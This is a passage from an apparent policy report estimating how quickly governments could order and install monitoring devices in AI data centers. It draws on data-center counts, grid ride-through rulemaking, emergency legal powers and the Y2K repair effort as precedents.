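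The total number of H100-equivalents gives a firmer upper limit on the number of large sites. About 19.5 million are outside the 99 sites, enough to fill at most 195 more sites of 100,000 each. Adding the 99 gives a maximum of about 290 sites above that threshold. The table repeats the calculation for lower thresholds, down to the 16 H100s in the draft MIRI treaty.

| Smallest site covered (H100-equivalents) | Size in 72-GPU Blackwell racks | Number of sites |
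|---|---|---|
| 769,000 | 4,200 | 5 |
| 100,000 | 550 | at most 290 |
| 10,000 | 55 | at most 2,050 |
| 1,000 | 5 or 6 | at most 19,600 |
| 16 | part of one rack | at most 1.2 million |

The true numbers are probably far lower, because one site well above a threshold uses computing power that could otherwise fill many small ones. But even a little computing power in small rooms adds many sites. If 1 percent of the total were in two-rack rooms with 64 H100s each, there would be about 5,600 rooms and 11,200 racks. They would need only twice as many monitoring devices as Abilene, but technicians would have to visit 5,600 places instead of one.

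A "site" may also be several buildings or only part of one. Epoch AI counts buildings within about 10 kilometers of each other as one data center if they share an operator or hardware owner, so the 99 sites include many more than 99 buildings. The Atlanta cluster occupies part of a building that SpaceXAI shares with other tenants, so an inspector there would need to know which racks the order covers.

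### How far to trust a count made from outside

Epoch AI recognizes AI data centers in satellite images by their cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations. It then estimates the IT power from the size and number of the cooling units, and the number of chips from the IT power. It believes 80 percent of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The method depends on identifying the equipment correctly. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious cooling fans outside.

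Chips are even harder to count. On November 6, 2026, Epoch AI revised its entry for a Huawei site in Wuhu, China. Its estimate of the site's computing power fell from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents, while the number of chips it had identified rose from about 101,000 of one type to about 173,000 of four types. Its estimate of the site's electrical power barely changed. A planner who had ordered parts based on the first count would have had too few, and many of them would have been the wrong version.

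Counts also go out of date. Epoch AI's figure for Colossus 2 rose from 946 megawatts in early November to 1,246 by the end of the month. At Abilene's ratio of about 147 kilowatts per rack, the extra 300 megawatts would power some 2,000 racks. A list from early November would not have included them, whether SpaceXAI added them that month or Epoch AI only learned of them then.

### Letting growth do the work

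A government could leave existing machines alone and require the change in everything that factories ship from some date on. Because the installed base is growing so fast, new equipment would soon outweigh old. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for October 2026. If the installed base grows at the same rate and owners retire nothing, then after T months it is 2^(T/9) times its original size. Equipment from before the starting date makes up 2^(−T/9) of the total, so the share installed since then is:

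1 − 2^(−T/9)

This gives a share of 50 percent after 9 months, 75 percent after 18, just over 90 percent after 30, about 94 percent after 36 and just over 99 percent after 60.

The nine-month doubling time is for sales, but the installed base grows at the same rate if sales grow steadily for long enough. The record fits this fairly well. Total computing power tripled in 2025 and grew 2.6-fold over the latest year that Epoch AI measured, so it doubled about every 7.6 and 8.7 months, respectively. A nine-month doubling time also implies that sales over any three months should make up 21 percent of all sales to date. Voronoi's figures for the last quarter of 2025 add up to 4.5 million H100-equivalents, or 23 percent of the 20 million sold by then.

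T starts when the changed hardware goes into service, not when governments issue the order. New chips with built-in security functions could take two years or more to arrive. If sales kept growing during those two years, the installed base would be 6.3 times as large before the first changed chip was running, with about 230 million H100-equivalents, all without the new functions. Scher and colleagues' argument that risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips applies fully here.

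### If sales slow or stop

Epoch AI expects annual spending on AI chips and data centers to approach $1 trillion in 2026, but sees no guarantee that rapid growth will last beyond that. It also finds signs that sales growth has slowed further, though these are not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Rubin sales begin.

The next table shows how much the new share of computing power depends on sales growth. The column for level sales assumes that chipmakers keep selling as much each month as they did at the starting date. At that rate, they would need about 13 months to add as much computing power as was already installed, so the new share after T months would be T/(T + 13).

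| Months after the starting date | Doubling every 9 months | Doubling every 12 months | Level sales | No sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 50% | 41% | 41% | 0% |
| 18 | 75% | 65% | 58% | 0% |
| 36 | 94% | 88% | 73% | 0% |
| 60 | 99% | 97% | 82% | 0% |

With level sales, reaching 90 percent takes almost ten years instead of two and a half.

The last column may be the relevant one in a crisis. Fighting or a trade embargo could cut off the factories, or governments could ban new AI chips as part of the same order. In either case no new equipment would arrive, so the old equipment's share of the total wouldn't shrink. Owners would probably also keep their old machines for longer, because they couldn't replace them. A government that wants to stop the growth of AI computing power therefore can't rely on new equipment to spread its monitoring devices.

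Retirement doesn't help much in the short run, because most of the equipment is new. If computing power doubles every nine months, 84 percent of what is in service is less than two years old. If every chip also runs for exactly five years, half of today's computing power will still be in service after 51 months, and a tenth after nearly 59 months. Those times are t50 and t90 for an order that covers the machines in service on the day it takes effect, if governments wait for owners to replace them.

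### Computing power and machines

Even when the formula holds, its percentages refer to computing power, and new chips give each machine more of it. Google's chip supplier Broadcom shipped about 65 percent more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but the total computing power of the TPUs it shipped doubled.

Rubin chips would widen the gap between new equipment's share of computing power and its share of racks. The middle estimate starts with 36 million H100-equivalents in 375,000 racks, and growth would add another 108 million over 18 months. If all of that growth came from Rubin chips, at 72 to a rack, it would fit in about 170,000 racks. New equipment would then provide 75 percent of the computing power but make up only 31 percent of the racks. This is an extreme case, since chipmakers will also go on selling weaker chips. But all 375,000 old racks would still be in place,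 with about 20 times as much computing power as OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

The same mismatch exists between sites today. CoreWeave's data center in Dalton, Georgia, has about 32,000 H100-equivalents in 12,750 B300 chips. Alibaba's site in Zhangbei, China, has almost the same computing power, but Epoch AI estimates that it uses 213,000 H20 chips, a weaker model that Nvidia designed to comply with American export controls. Dalton would need 177 monitoring devices at 72 chips per rack, while Zhangbei would need about 6,700 at 32 chips per rack. That is more than the whole Abilene campus would need, though Abilene has 32 times as much computing power as Zhangbei.

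## Getting a binding order: how long the decision takes

The critical-path example allowed four months to obtain the binding order. No government has ordered a retrofit of AI hardware, so the closest available check on that estimate is an order American regulators are now preparing, which would require data centers to stay connected to the grid when a power line fails. Dates are available for nearly every step of that effort.

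### What the regulators want

A short circuit on a power line makes the voltage nearby dip until automatic switches isolate the line, usually within a fraction of a second. Many data centers respond by switching to their own backup power. If enough of them switch at once, the grid has too much generation for the remaining demand, and its frequency and voltage jump. The remedy is for data centers to stay connected during brief disturbances, which is called ride-through.

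PJM's *Draft of Ride Through Tariff and Manual Revisions for Large Computational Loads* (2026) shows how detailed such a rule has to be. PJM runs the largest American grid, which stretches from the mid-Atlantic coast to Chicago. Under the draft, a data center would have to stay connected for at least half a second if the voltage fell to between 50 and 80 percent of normal, and for at least a quarter of a second if it fell further. The site would have to return to 90 percent of its earlier consumption within two seconds of the voltage recovering.

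Some operators could probably comply by changing the settings of their backup systems, without new parts. The effort is therefore of little use for estimating installation times, but it is a good guide to how long regulators take to decide.

### The dates

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the reliability standards for the grid. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them and can order NERC to write more. NERC has been analyzing unexpected losses of data center load since 2022, according to its *Board of Trustees Mid-year Meeting* (2026). The table counts time from the first large loss in Virginia. ERCOT operates the grid in most of Texas.

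| Date | Months since first large loss | Step |
|---|---|---|
| July 10, 2024 | 0 | About 1,500 megawatts of load drops off the grid |
| February 17, 2025 | 7 | The same happens again |
| September 9, 2025 | 14 | NERC issues a Level 2 alert, which recommends practices |
| November 14, 2025 | 16 | ERCOT proposes a ride-through rule |
| May 4, 2026 | 22 | NERC issues a Level 3 alert, its most urgent kind |
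| July 2026 | 24 | Texas regulators approve ERCOT's rule |
| July 16, 2026 | 24 | FERC orders NERC to file standards by December 31 |
| July 22, 2026 | 24 | About 3,800 megawatts drops off in Virginia |
| November 16, 2026 | 28 | PJM asks FERC to approve its own ride-through rule |
| January 16, 2027 | 30 | PJM's rule takes effect, if FERC agrees |
| January 16, 2028 | 42 | Deadline for most of PJM's existing data centers |

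### An alert that could not reach the data centers

NERC's board approved the Level 3 alert on April 16, 2026, and the alert went out 18 days later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NERC Signals Rare Level 3 Alert on Large Loads and Data Centers* (2026) calls it a rare step. The text, NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), sets out seven "essential actions":

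1. Collect detailed technical data from data centers and model how they behave.
2. Study where a sudden loss of their load could make the grid unstable.
3. Review a site again when it grows, changes its electrical settings or switches to a different use, such as AI training.
4. Test each new site before it goes into service.
5. Correct weaknesses so that ordinary faults no longer cause load losses.
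6. Install recorders that capture how a site behaves during a disturbance.
7. Set up direct communication with data centers and send them instructions in an emergency.

All seven actions are addressed to companies that plan, own or run the grid. These companies only had to acknowledge the alert within a week and report on their progress by August 3. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) says companies "must implement" the actions, but the alert itself does not require them to do so and sets no penalty for ignoring the actions.

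Data centers had to do even less, because NERC can enforce its standards only against registered organizations, and data centers weren't registered. Under the sixth action, for example, a grid company that wants a recorder at a data center may need the owner's help to install one, or access to one the owner already has. A government trying to place monitoring devices in AI data centers through electric utilities would have the same problem.

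NERC responded with a new registration category, which in its April 2026 draft covered sites of at least 20 megawatts connected at 60 kilovolts or more. By August, a later draft had separate entries for owners and operators and higher thresholds of 50 megawatts and 100 kilovolts (Wharton, 2026, *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*). At the average computing power per megawatt of the sites in Epoch AI's database, 50 megawatts of computing equipment is roughly 50,000 H100-equivalents. A register with that threshold would give a government legal contacts for the largest AI sites, but would omit many that are big enough to matter under the draft AI treaty.

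### The loss of July 22, 2026

Early reports and *Large Load Risk* (Henry, 2026) put the loss in Northern Virginia at roughly 3,000 megawatts, but that figure is accurate only for the first of two waves.

At 7:56 that morning, a conductor pulled out of its sleeve on a 230-kilovolt line belonging to the utility Dominion. The line's protection worked as designed, but data centers using 2,970 megawatts disconnected from the grid. This raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 megawatts to disconnect about a minute later. The two waves add up to 4,069 megawatts, but PJM puts the total at about 3,800 and Dominion at 3,869. Dominion's preliminary findings don't explain the difference. The grid was back within its permitted limits in nine minutes, and the data centers reconnected within half an hour.

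Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said, "They should not disconnect from the grid," in PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event*.

### What regulators did next

Six days before the loss, FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) gave NERC until December 31 to file its first standards for data centers, because FERC wanted "greater certainty than provided by voluntary timelines". NERC also has until March 1, 2027 to submit a plan for further standards. The order doesn't itself bind any data center, according to Snell & Wilmer's *FERC Moves to Bring Data Centers and Other Computational Loads*. The first standards won't fix the problem directly either, because they deal with connection requirements and technical data. Wharton expects minimum ride-through requirements only in 2027.

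PJM moved faster, presenting a draft 48 days after the July loss and filing its proposal with FERC after 117 days. Patel (2026), in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, reports that NERC submitted a separate proposal, also in November. Under PJM's proposal, described in PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability* (2026), new data centers of 50 megawatts or more would have to comply as a condition of connecting. Existing ones, which use around 10 gigawatts, would have one year to comply from the effective date or the start of commercial operation, whichever is later.

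If FERC agrees to the requested date, PJM will have gone from the July loss to a binding rule in 178 days, or almost six months. Sixty-one of those days fall between the filing and the effective date. Federal law normally requires 60 days' notice for such a change, but FERC can waive it, so a crisis order could take effect up to two months sooner. PJM spent most of the remaining 117 days on drafting and consultation, and it had earlier work to build on. FERC had already questioned its lack of a ride-through requirement on June 18, and PJM could compare its draft with rules from Texas and elsewhere.

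Four months is thus plausible for a domestic order if regulators already know what they want and have a text to copy, but optimistic for a monitoring device that nobody has specified. PJM had seen two similar losses before July 22, the first of them two years earlier, and neither led it to file a rule. That delay was four times as long as the rulemaking, and a timetable that starts on the day governments agree there is a crisis leaves it out.

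### Existing sites in Texas

ERCOT's rule took about eight months from proposal to approval, but it exempts most existing data centers. According to *PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements* (Egan and Choi, 2026), the exemption covers data centers that were operating or had permission to connect to power by November 14, 2025, the date of the proposal, and those that had signed a connection agreement before then. This cutoff meant that developers could not escape the rule by signing agreements while regulators were still debating it. The part of the rule covering voltages between 50 and 80 percent of normal becomes fully enforceable only after January 1, 2028.

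Texas Senate Bill 6, signed in June 2025, treats existing sites in a similar way. The law generally covers users of at least 75 megawatts. Those connected after December 31, 2025 must have equipment that lets the utility cut their consumption when a power shortage forces the grid operator to disconnect customers. Sites connected earlier don't have to add the equipment.

Exempting existing sites makes a rule easier to pass, because the owners with the most to lose have less reason to fight it. But the rule then covers most equipment only after growth has made the old equipment a small share of the total. PJM couldn't exempt existing sites, because the data centers that dropped off the grid in July were already connected. A government worried about AI systems that are already running would be in the same position, and should expect more resistance than Texas met.

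PJM considered treating urgent cases differently. Its September draft would have let it require any existing site that was making the grid unstable to comply within 90 days or sooner. In a footnote, PJM said it was exploring extensions.

### Emergency powers in the United States

Existing emergency laws can cut the decision to days or hours, but each covers only certain actions. Those for electricity are the easiest to use. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary order temporary changes to the generation and delivery of power in an emergency, without notice or a hearing. Grid operators can also act on data centers within minutes. During a heat wave on July 2, 2026, the grid operator PJM had approval to curtail them "as a last resort" (DiGangi, 2026, *PJM anticipates new peak demand record as heat wave tests power grid*). That evening, according to the regional reliability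 body ReliabilityFirst, PJM warned large users in three areas that they might have to switch to backup generators within 15 minutes. PJM didn't end up giving the instruction.

These powers exist to keep the grid working, and they don't authorize installing monitoring devices. Using them to stop AI computing would invite a legal challenge, and a data center with its own generators could keep running anyway.

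Section 706 of the Communications Act comes closer to authorizing a hardware order. Once the president has proclaimed a state or threat of war, it allows the government to close any facility for wire communication and remove its equipment. Congress wrote it with telephone and telegraph networks in mind, and it is unsettled whether an AI data center counts as such a facility.

The Defense Production Act, parts of which Congress has to renew periodically, is more useful for the supply side. It lets the government put its own orders first in a factory's queue, which could speed up production of monitoring devices. In an October 2023 executive order, President Biden also used the act to collect information, giving the Commerce Department 90 days to require companies to report the location and computing power of their large clusters. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

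A president who goes beyond these laws can act at once, but a court may soon overturn the order. On April 8, 1952, President Truman ordered the seizure of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court struck the order down 55 days later. Data center owners who expected a similar ruling might do as little as possible in the meantime.

### Emergency powers in the EU and China

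The European Union's quickest route is Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets member governments adopt emergency economic measures without the European Parliament's consent. In 2022 they used it to cap the revenues of electricity producers. The European Commission proposed the cap on September 14, governments adopted it 22 days later, on October 6, and companies had to comply from December 1, 78 days after the proposal. But Article 122 is meant for economic difficulties such as shortages, so using it against a danger from AI would be open to challenge. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission seek to restrict a general-purpose AI model or withdraw it from the market, but this power applies to models rather than hardware. Orders to alter hardware on national security grounds would probably have to come from each member state.

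China has broader powers and has used them quickly. Its National Defense Mobilization Law allows the state to requisition civilian equipment and facilities once it has ordered mobilization. In peacetime, local governments can act through state-owned power companies. On Friday, June 18, 2021, authorities in Sichuan province ordered 26 suspected cryptocurrency mines to be closed by Sunday.

The Bitcoin mines are a close comparison because they are also buildings full of specialized chips. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, China's reported share of Bitcoin mining fell to zero in July and August 2021 but was back at about 22 percent in September. The Cambridge researchers suspected that some miners had kept operating covertly and hidden their location. The data came from mining pools, so both figures are approximate. Still, a lot of equipment evidently remained usable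 after the order, even though enforcing it on known sites took only two days.

A shutdown order could come within days in China or the United States, and within weeks in the EU. An order to install new hardware would take longer everywhere, because officials have to write a specification that factories and owners can follow.

### Agreement across borders

In late 2026, governments were far from agreeing on a common order. On November 9, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) lists France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among the signers. The signers promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

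The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call. The two countries have 88 percent of the world's AI computing power, according to the map of clusters by Visuals for Humans. Google and Meta owned more than a third of the world total at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimates. Even a strict version of the Paris Call would not have covered most of the hardware.

Two weeks later, on November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Even if countries meet that November 2027 deadline, the framework might not be binding. Treaties usually need ratification as well. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances took effect about 15 months after the first countries signed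 it. At that pace, an AI treaty signed in November 2027 would take effect in early 2029, and the 120 days in the draft AI treaty would begin only then.

The UN Security Council can act within weeks. On September 28, 2001, 17 days after the September 11 attacks, it adopted Resolution 1373, which required every member state to freeze terrorists' assets. A similar resolution could require all states to disconnect or monitor large AI clusters. Any of the five permanent members, including the United States and China, could veto it, and each state would still have to order its own companies to comply.

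The United States and China could also skip the treaty and issue matching domestic orders. These would cover most of the computing power without requiring other countries to act, but each government would want evidence that the other was complying. International decision times therefore range from a few weeks to several years, depending mainly on whether Washington and Beijing agree. Drafting a text in advance would shorten the work that follows an agreement, but it can't replace the agreement itself.

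### Why companies may wait for an order

The largest owners could in principle agree among themselves to start disconnecting cables or fitting monitoring devices before any government acts. American antitrust law gives them a reason not to, because it prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrict trade, and a joint promise to run fewer chips could look like an agreement to limit supply. Private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses.

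On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Public statements alone seem weak evidence of an agreement. But if they are enough to prompt a lawsuit, company lawyers will be wary of private meetings about when to switch off equipment.

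The companies disagree about how much this matters. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Both can be right, because a company can fit devices in its own racks without anyone's permission but may be unwilling to bear the cost unless its rivals do too.

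Most antitrust experts who responded to the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could help most with technical preparation, because competitors often develop common standards legally, and agreeing on where a monitoring device attaches is much easier to defend than agreeing on how many chips to run.

The Defense Production Act offers a middle way by giving companies a defense against antitrust claims if they cooperate under a voluntary agreement that the government sponsors and supervises. The Federal Emergency Management Agency set one up for medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. It held a public meeting on the draft in May 2020, and the agreement took effect in August. Those three months are only slightly shorter than PJM's 117 days, so in a crisis such an agreement would save little time unless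 officials had prepared it beforehand. A binding order avoids most of the antitrust problem because each company is obeying the law and doesn't need an agreement with its rivals.

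## The Year 2000 repairs: a worldwide program with a fixed deadline

Once an order exists, thousands of separate owners have to carry it out. In the late 1990s, governments and companies in more than 170 countries checked and repaired their computers before the same date, January 1, 2000. There are good records of how fast some of them worked.

The Year 2000 problem (Y2K) arose because programmers had saved storage by recording only the last two digits of the year. A computer could therefore mistake 2000 for 1900 and reject a valid bank card or sort new records ahead of old ones. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) describes three main repairs. Programmers could expand every date to four digits, which was thorough but expensive because connected systems had to change too. They could keep the two-digit dates and have the program work out the century, for example by treating 00 to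 19 as 2000 to 2019. Or they could replace the whole system. Some machines also needed new hardware.

### How fast US agencies finished

The US government kept the most useful record. From May 1997, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had 24 large departments and agencies report each quarter on their "mission-critical" systems. Willemssen (1999) presented the quarterly figures to Congress on behalf of its auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), in *Year 2000 Computing Challenge*. The figure for March 1999, the deadline for every system, comes from *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (Willemssen, 1999), and the last figure comes from GAO's review of the whole effort, *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000).

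| Date | Months since the first report | Critical systems reported compliant |
|---|---|---|
| May 1997 | 0 | 21% |
| August 1997 | 3 | 19% |
| November 1997 | 6 | 27% |
| February 1998 | 9 | 35% |
| May 1998 | 12 | 40% |
| August 1998 | 15 | 50% |
| November 1998 | 18 | 61% |
| February 1999 | 21 | 79% |
| March 1999 (deadline) | 22 | 92% |
| Mid-May 1999 | 24 | 93% |
| December 1999 | 31 | 99.9% |

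The agencies' share of compliant systems rose by 71 percentage points in the 22 months before the deadline, then took nine more months to rise the last 8. Counting from the first report, t50 was 15 months, t90 was almost 22, and t99 was somewhere between 24 and 31. These times make the repairs look slightly faster than they were, because a fifth of the systems were already compliant at the start. Agencies took about 18 months to finish half of the systems that weren't.

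Progress averaged 1.6 points a month until February 1998, 4.4 points from then until the deadline, and less than one point afterward. The total rose 13 points in the last few weeks before the deadline and only one point in the six weeks after it. Agencies may have worked harder as the deadline approached or become more willing to call a system finished. Eleven of the 24 agencies missed the deadline for at least some systems, including some of the most important, such as those the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) used for radar and communications.

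State governments were further behind. In June 1999, with about six months left, 18 of the 48 states and territories that gave figures had finished work on less than three-quarters of their critical systems.

The 22 months also exclude years of warning. In January 1988, a federal standards body recommended four-digit years for exchanging data, and in April 1996, a House subcommittee held the first congressional hearing on Y2K. As with PJM's ride-through rule, the delay before the work began was much longer than the work itself.

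### Listing, repairing and testing

GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1997), a guide for agencies, divided the work into five phases:

1. Awareness: explain the problem to senior managers and appoint someone to run the program.
2. Assessment: list the systems and decide which to repair first.
3. Renovation: repair, replace or retire them.
4. Validation: test the results.
5. Implementation: put the repaired systems into service.

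GAO wanted renovation finished by mid-1998, which left about 18 months for the last two phases. It expected testing alone to take more than a year at some agencies and to use over half of the budget. *Reflection on Y2K* (Young, 2000), a project manager's account based on several companies' experience, puts testing at 50 to 80 percent of the total effort.

Testing took so long because a repair could introduce new errors and a repaired system had to exchange data with systems that other people had repaired differently. Some agencies couldn't shut down a working system to test it, so they needed a second copy for testing. GAO expected formal tests to catch 80 to 90 percent of software errors and users to discover the rest, so schedules had to include time for further repairs.

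The hypothetical timetable for the AI monitoring device allows five months for development and testing, which is optimistic by the standards of Y2K. The device would be easier to test in one respect, though, because engineers could test it once on each model of rack, whereas many of the systems repaired for Y2K were one of a kind.

Assessment was also slower than managers expected. According to the head of the federal Y2K effort, no federal agency had a complete list of its computer systems beforehand. In August 1997, 12 of the 24 agencies still hadn't finished assessment, and they accounted for about 70 percent of the expected cost. Their lists were probably still changing, which may be why reported compliance fell that summer. Young describes companies that thought they had started early but spent months finding out what they owned.

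An agency that started slowly could still catch up. In January 1998 the FAA had an incomplete inventory, no overall strategy and no schedule. Twenty months later GAO described its progress as excellent.

### Checking hundreds of controllers to find three faults

The work most like a hardware retrofit involved embedded systems, the small computers inside elevators, pumps, alarms and production lines. A UK government report that Thomas cites put the number in use worldwide at about 7 billion in 1996. One oil company had more than 40,000 microprocessors on its offshore platforms. In 1999 the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem warned that owners might have to replace millions of chips, most of them hard to reach or modify.

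Research in 1997 found that about 5 percent of embedded systems failed Y2K tests. The rate was around 15 percent in manufacturing, and between 50 and 80 percent for more sophisticated systems. The food company Kraft found a much lower rate when it checked 832 of its production-line controllers. Of these, 83 used dates, and 4 percent of those had a date problem, so about three controllers, or 0.4 percent of all those checked, were faulty.

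By the end of 1999 the expected number of faults was lower still. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, says that forecasts from late 1998 and early 1999 were that 2 to 3 percent of embedded chips would fail, but tests in the last quarter of 1999 pointed to 0.001 percent, at least 2,000 times lower.

These rates don't all measure the same thing. A machine could fail a compliance test by printing the wrong year in a log and still do its job. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), a UN-backed body, reported that a "failure" in this kind of equipment often gave managers incorrect information without interrupting service. So the 5 percent figure could be accurate even if very few machines would have stopped.

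Kraft still had to check all 832 controllers, because nobody knew in advance which three were faulty. If each check took an hour and each repair took two working days, Kraft would have spent 832 hours on checks and about 50 on repairs. Inspection can easily take more work than repair when faults are rare and invisible from outside.

Legal and political pressure increased the number of checks. A National Research Council study of the US Air Force quotes a member of one command who counted "1,000 times more infrastructure items" than computer items. Staff at one base listed traffic lights and railroad crossing barriers. Another officer recalled that a check could be skipped only with a guarantee that nothing could go wrong, which nobody could give.

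The checks could be disruptive too. When Chrysler set the clocks at one of its assembly plants forward to December 31, 1999, the security system stopped letting anyone in or out. In mid-1998 the operators of a Swedish nuclear plant tried the same test, and the reactor shut down.

An order to put a monitoring device on every AI rack would lead to few wasted inspections, since every rack would need the device. An order covering every cluster above 16 H100s would be more like Kraft's problem, because officials would have to inspect many ordinary server rooms to find the few with enough AI chips. Those visits could take longer than the installations.

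Sharing test results reduced the work. Early on, nobody knew which equipment in power plants, telephone systems or elevators might have a date problem. Serious risks turned out to be limited to a few situations, and owners who started late could skip much of the testing. The US Food and Drug Administration's website listing the Year 2000 status of medical devices received about 317,000 inquiries in 18 months. A similar public list, giving the result of fitting the device to each AI server model, would save every owner from repeating the same trial.

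### Replacing equipment in many places

Visa's experience shows how long it took to reach equipment spread over many sites. The payment company found that about a tenth of the card machines in shops rejected cards expiring in 2000. A year after its first deadline for fixing them, some 1.3 million outlets worldwide still had the problem. Visa then prepared to fine the banks responsible every month until they complied. It had already asked banks to stop issuing cards with that expiry date, a stopgap that worked without visits to shops.

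The US State Department had to repair 38 critical systems. In October 1998 only one was ready, partly because the department was still shipping equipment to 250 posts abroad and getting security clearances for technicians. An official called it "a real logistical maze" in McCaffery's *Year 2000*, a magazine report from May 1999. By March 31, 1999, the department had finished 31 systems. Much of the time went to getting parts and people to the right places, and the same is likely to be true for AI data centers in remote areas.

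### Programmers and the price of a repair

Many of the faulty programs were in COBOL, an old business language that few younger programmers knew. Retired programmers came back for high pay, sometimes to correct their own mistakes. Salaries rose so fast that staff kept changing jobs, and Thomas recalls that many left without documenting their changes to important programs. The consulting firm Deloitte rented an aircraft hangar and filled the local hotels with consultants to work on General Motors' European systems.

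The US government competed for the same people. It let agencies rehire retired federal employees for Y2K work without the usual cut in salary or military pension. Agencies could also pay groups of programmers up to 10 percent extra to stay, or 25 percent with special approval. The Treasury credited such incentives with solving the staffing problem at the tax service. In October 1998 Congress added $3.35 billion in emergency funds, which agencies could use for problems they discovered late.

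Repairs became cheaper, although forecasters had expected the shortage to drive up prices. According to the International Y2K Cooperation Center, estimates in 1996 put the cost at $1 to $2 per line of business mainframe code, rising to more than $4 by 1998. The actual cost fell to a few cents per line because software tools became very good at finding and correcting the dates. At that rate, repairing a program of 500,000 lines would cost perhaps $25,000, rather than the forecast of over $2 million.

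Young is less impressed by the tools, which "typically fell somewhat short of expectations" and left more manual work than companies had planned. Young also reports that contractors' prices kept rising as the deadline approached and that some firms stopped taking orders. Both accounts can be right if the Center's figure covers only correcting code and Young is describing whole projects. If testing was half of the work, even tools that corrected all the code automatically would have cut the total work by at most half.

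Cheaper tools and shared knowledge let late starters catch up. The Center says that the best code-checking tools didn't exist in 1998 but greatly sped up repairs and tests in 1999. The Senate committee concluded that outsiders had probably underestimated how much repair work other countries did in the last two months of 1999. For AI data centers, new tools, including AI itself, might also shorten the design and inventory stages, but software can't do the installation.

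### Who kept up the pressure

President Clinton set up the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion on February 4, 1998, under John Koskinen, when agencies reported that 35 percent of their critical systems were compliant. The Council oversaw federal agencies and formed more than 25 working groups for industries such as electricity and banking. Agencies' average monthly progress then nearly tripled. Some of this increase would probably have happened anyway, because tools were improving and the deadline was getting closer.

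Publicity also helped. From September 1997, Representative Stephen Horn graded agencies on public report cards, and the Defense Department's first grade was a C-minus. The Energy Department said the report cards got senior managers' attention. The Defense Department said its turning point came in August 1998, when the defense secretary told its leaders to treat Y2K as a major threat to military readiness.

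For private companies, auditors may have mattered more than regulators. By 1997 most audit firms had warned clients that they might not be able to approve the accounts of a company whose critical systems lacked Y2K certification. The warnings set off a rush for certificates, which some suppliers exploited by refusing to certify equipment that had never contained a clock, so that customers would buy new models. By contrast, American rules on disclosing risks to investors had little effect at first. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem found companies' March 1998 disclosures disappointing.

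Companies were also afraid to share information. The Council's final report attributed this to antitrust concerns, the threat of lawsuits and ordinary rivalry. AI companies cite much the same obstacles today. Senator Robert Bennett introduced a bill to limit these legal risks on July 30, 1998, and it became law 81 days later, on October 19. Large telephone companies then offered to share what they knew with smaller ones, and electric utilities held regional meetings on problems and solutions. The law passed quickly compared with the decisions in the previous section, but only 14 months before the deadline.

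International coordination started even later. About 120 countries sent representatives to a UN meeting in December 1998, and Koskinen thought that perhaps half of them weren't sure why they were there. The International Y2K Cooperation Center opened with World Bank funding in February 1999, less than 11 months before the deadline. More than 170 countries attended a second meeting in June, and by then nearly all had a serious national program. The Center circulated technical information, organized regional conferences and published countries' own reports of their progress, but it had no power to give orders.

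### Reported compliance and actual compliance

Agencies reported the federal percentages themselves, and some of the reports were wrong. By the end of 1998, the health department had reported that 54 of the external systems that process Medicare claims were compliant. An independent contractor later found serious problems, and GAO concluded that none of the 54 was ready. McCaffery gives the total number of external Medicare systems as 75, so the department reported about 72 percent compliance when the true figure may have been zero.

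Other checks found smaller errors. The Commerce Department moved one system back to noncompliant, the health department moved back four, and the Environmental Protection Agency found a date error in a system it had thought was finished. Visits to state governments also showed that some of their reports were too optimistic. So the true t90 for federal systems was probably later than March 1999, though nobody checked enough systems to say by how much.

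The International Y2K Cooperation Center drew a different lesson and listed "Value self-reporting" among its recommendations. It found that national coordinators had predicted the outcome in their own countries more accurately than outside experts, who had expected much worse. The Center reasoned that the coordinators had reason to be cautious because they knew everyone would see the results on January 1. It was defending its own network, but its explanation is plausible and fits the Medicare case, where the reports came a year before anyone could see whether the systems worked.

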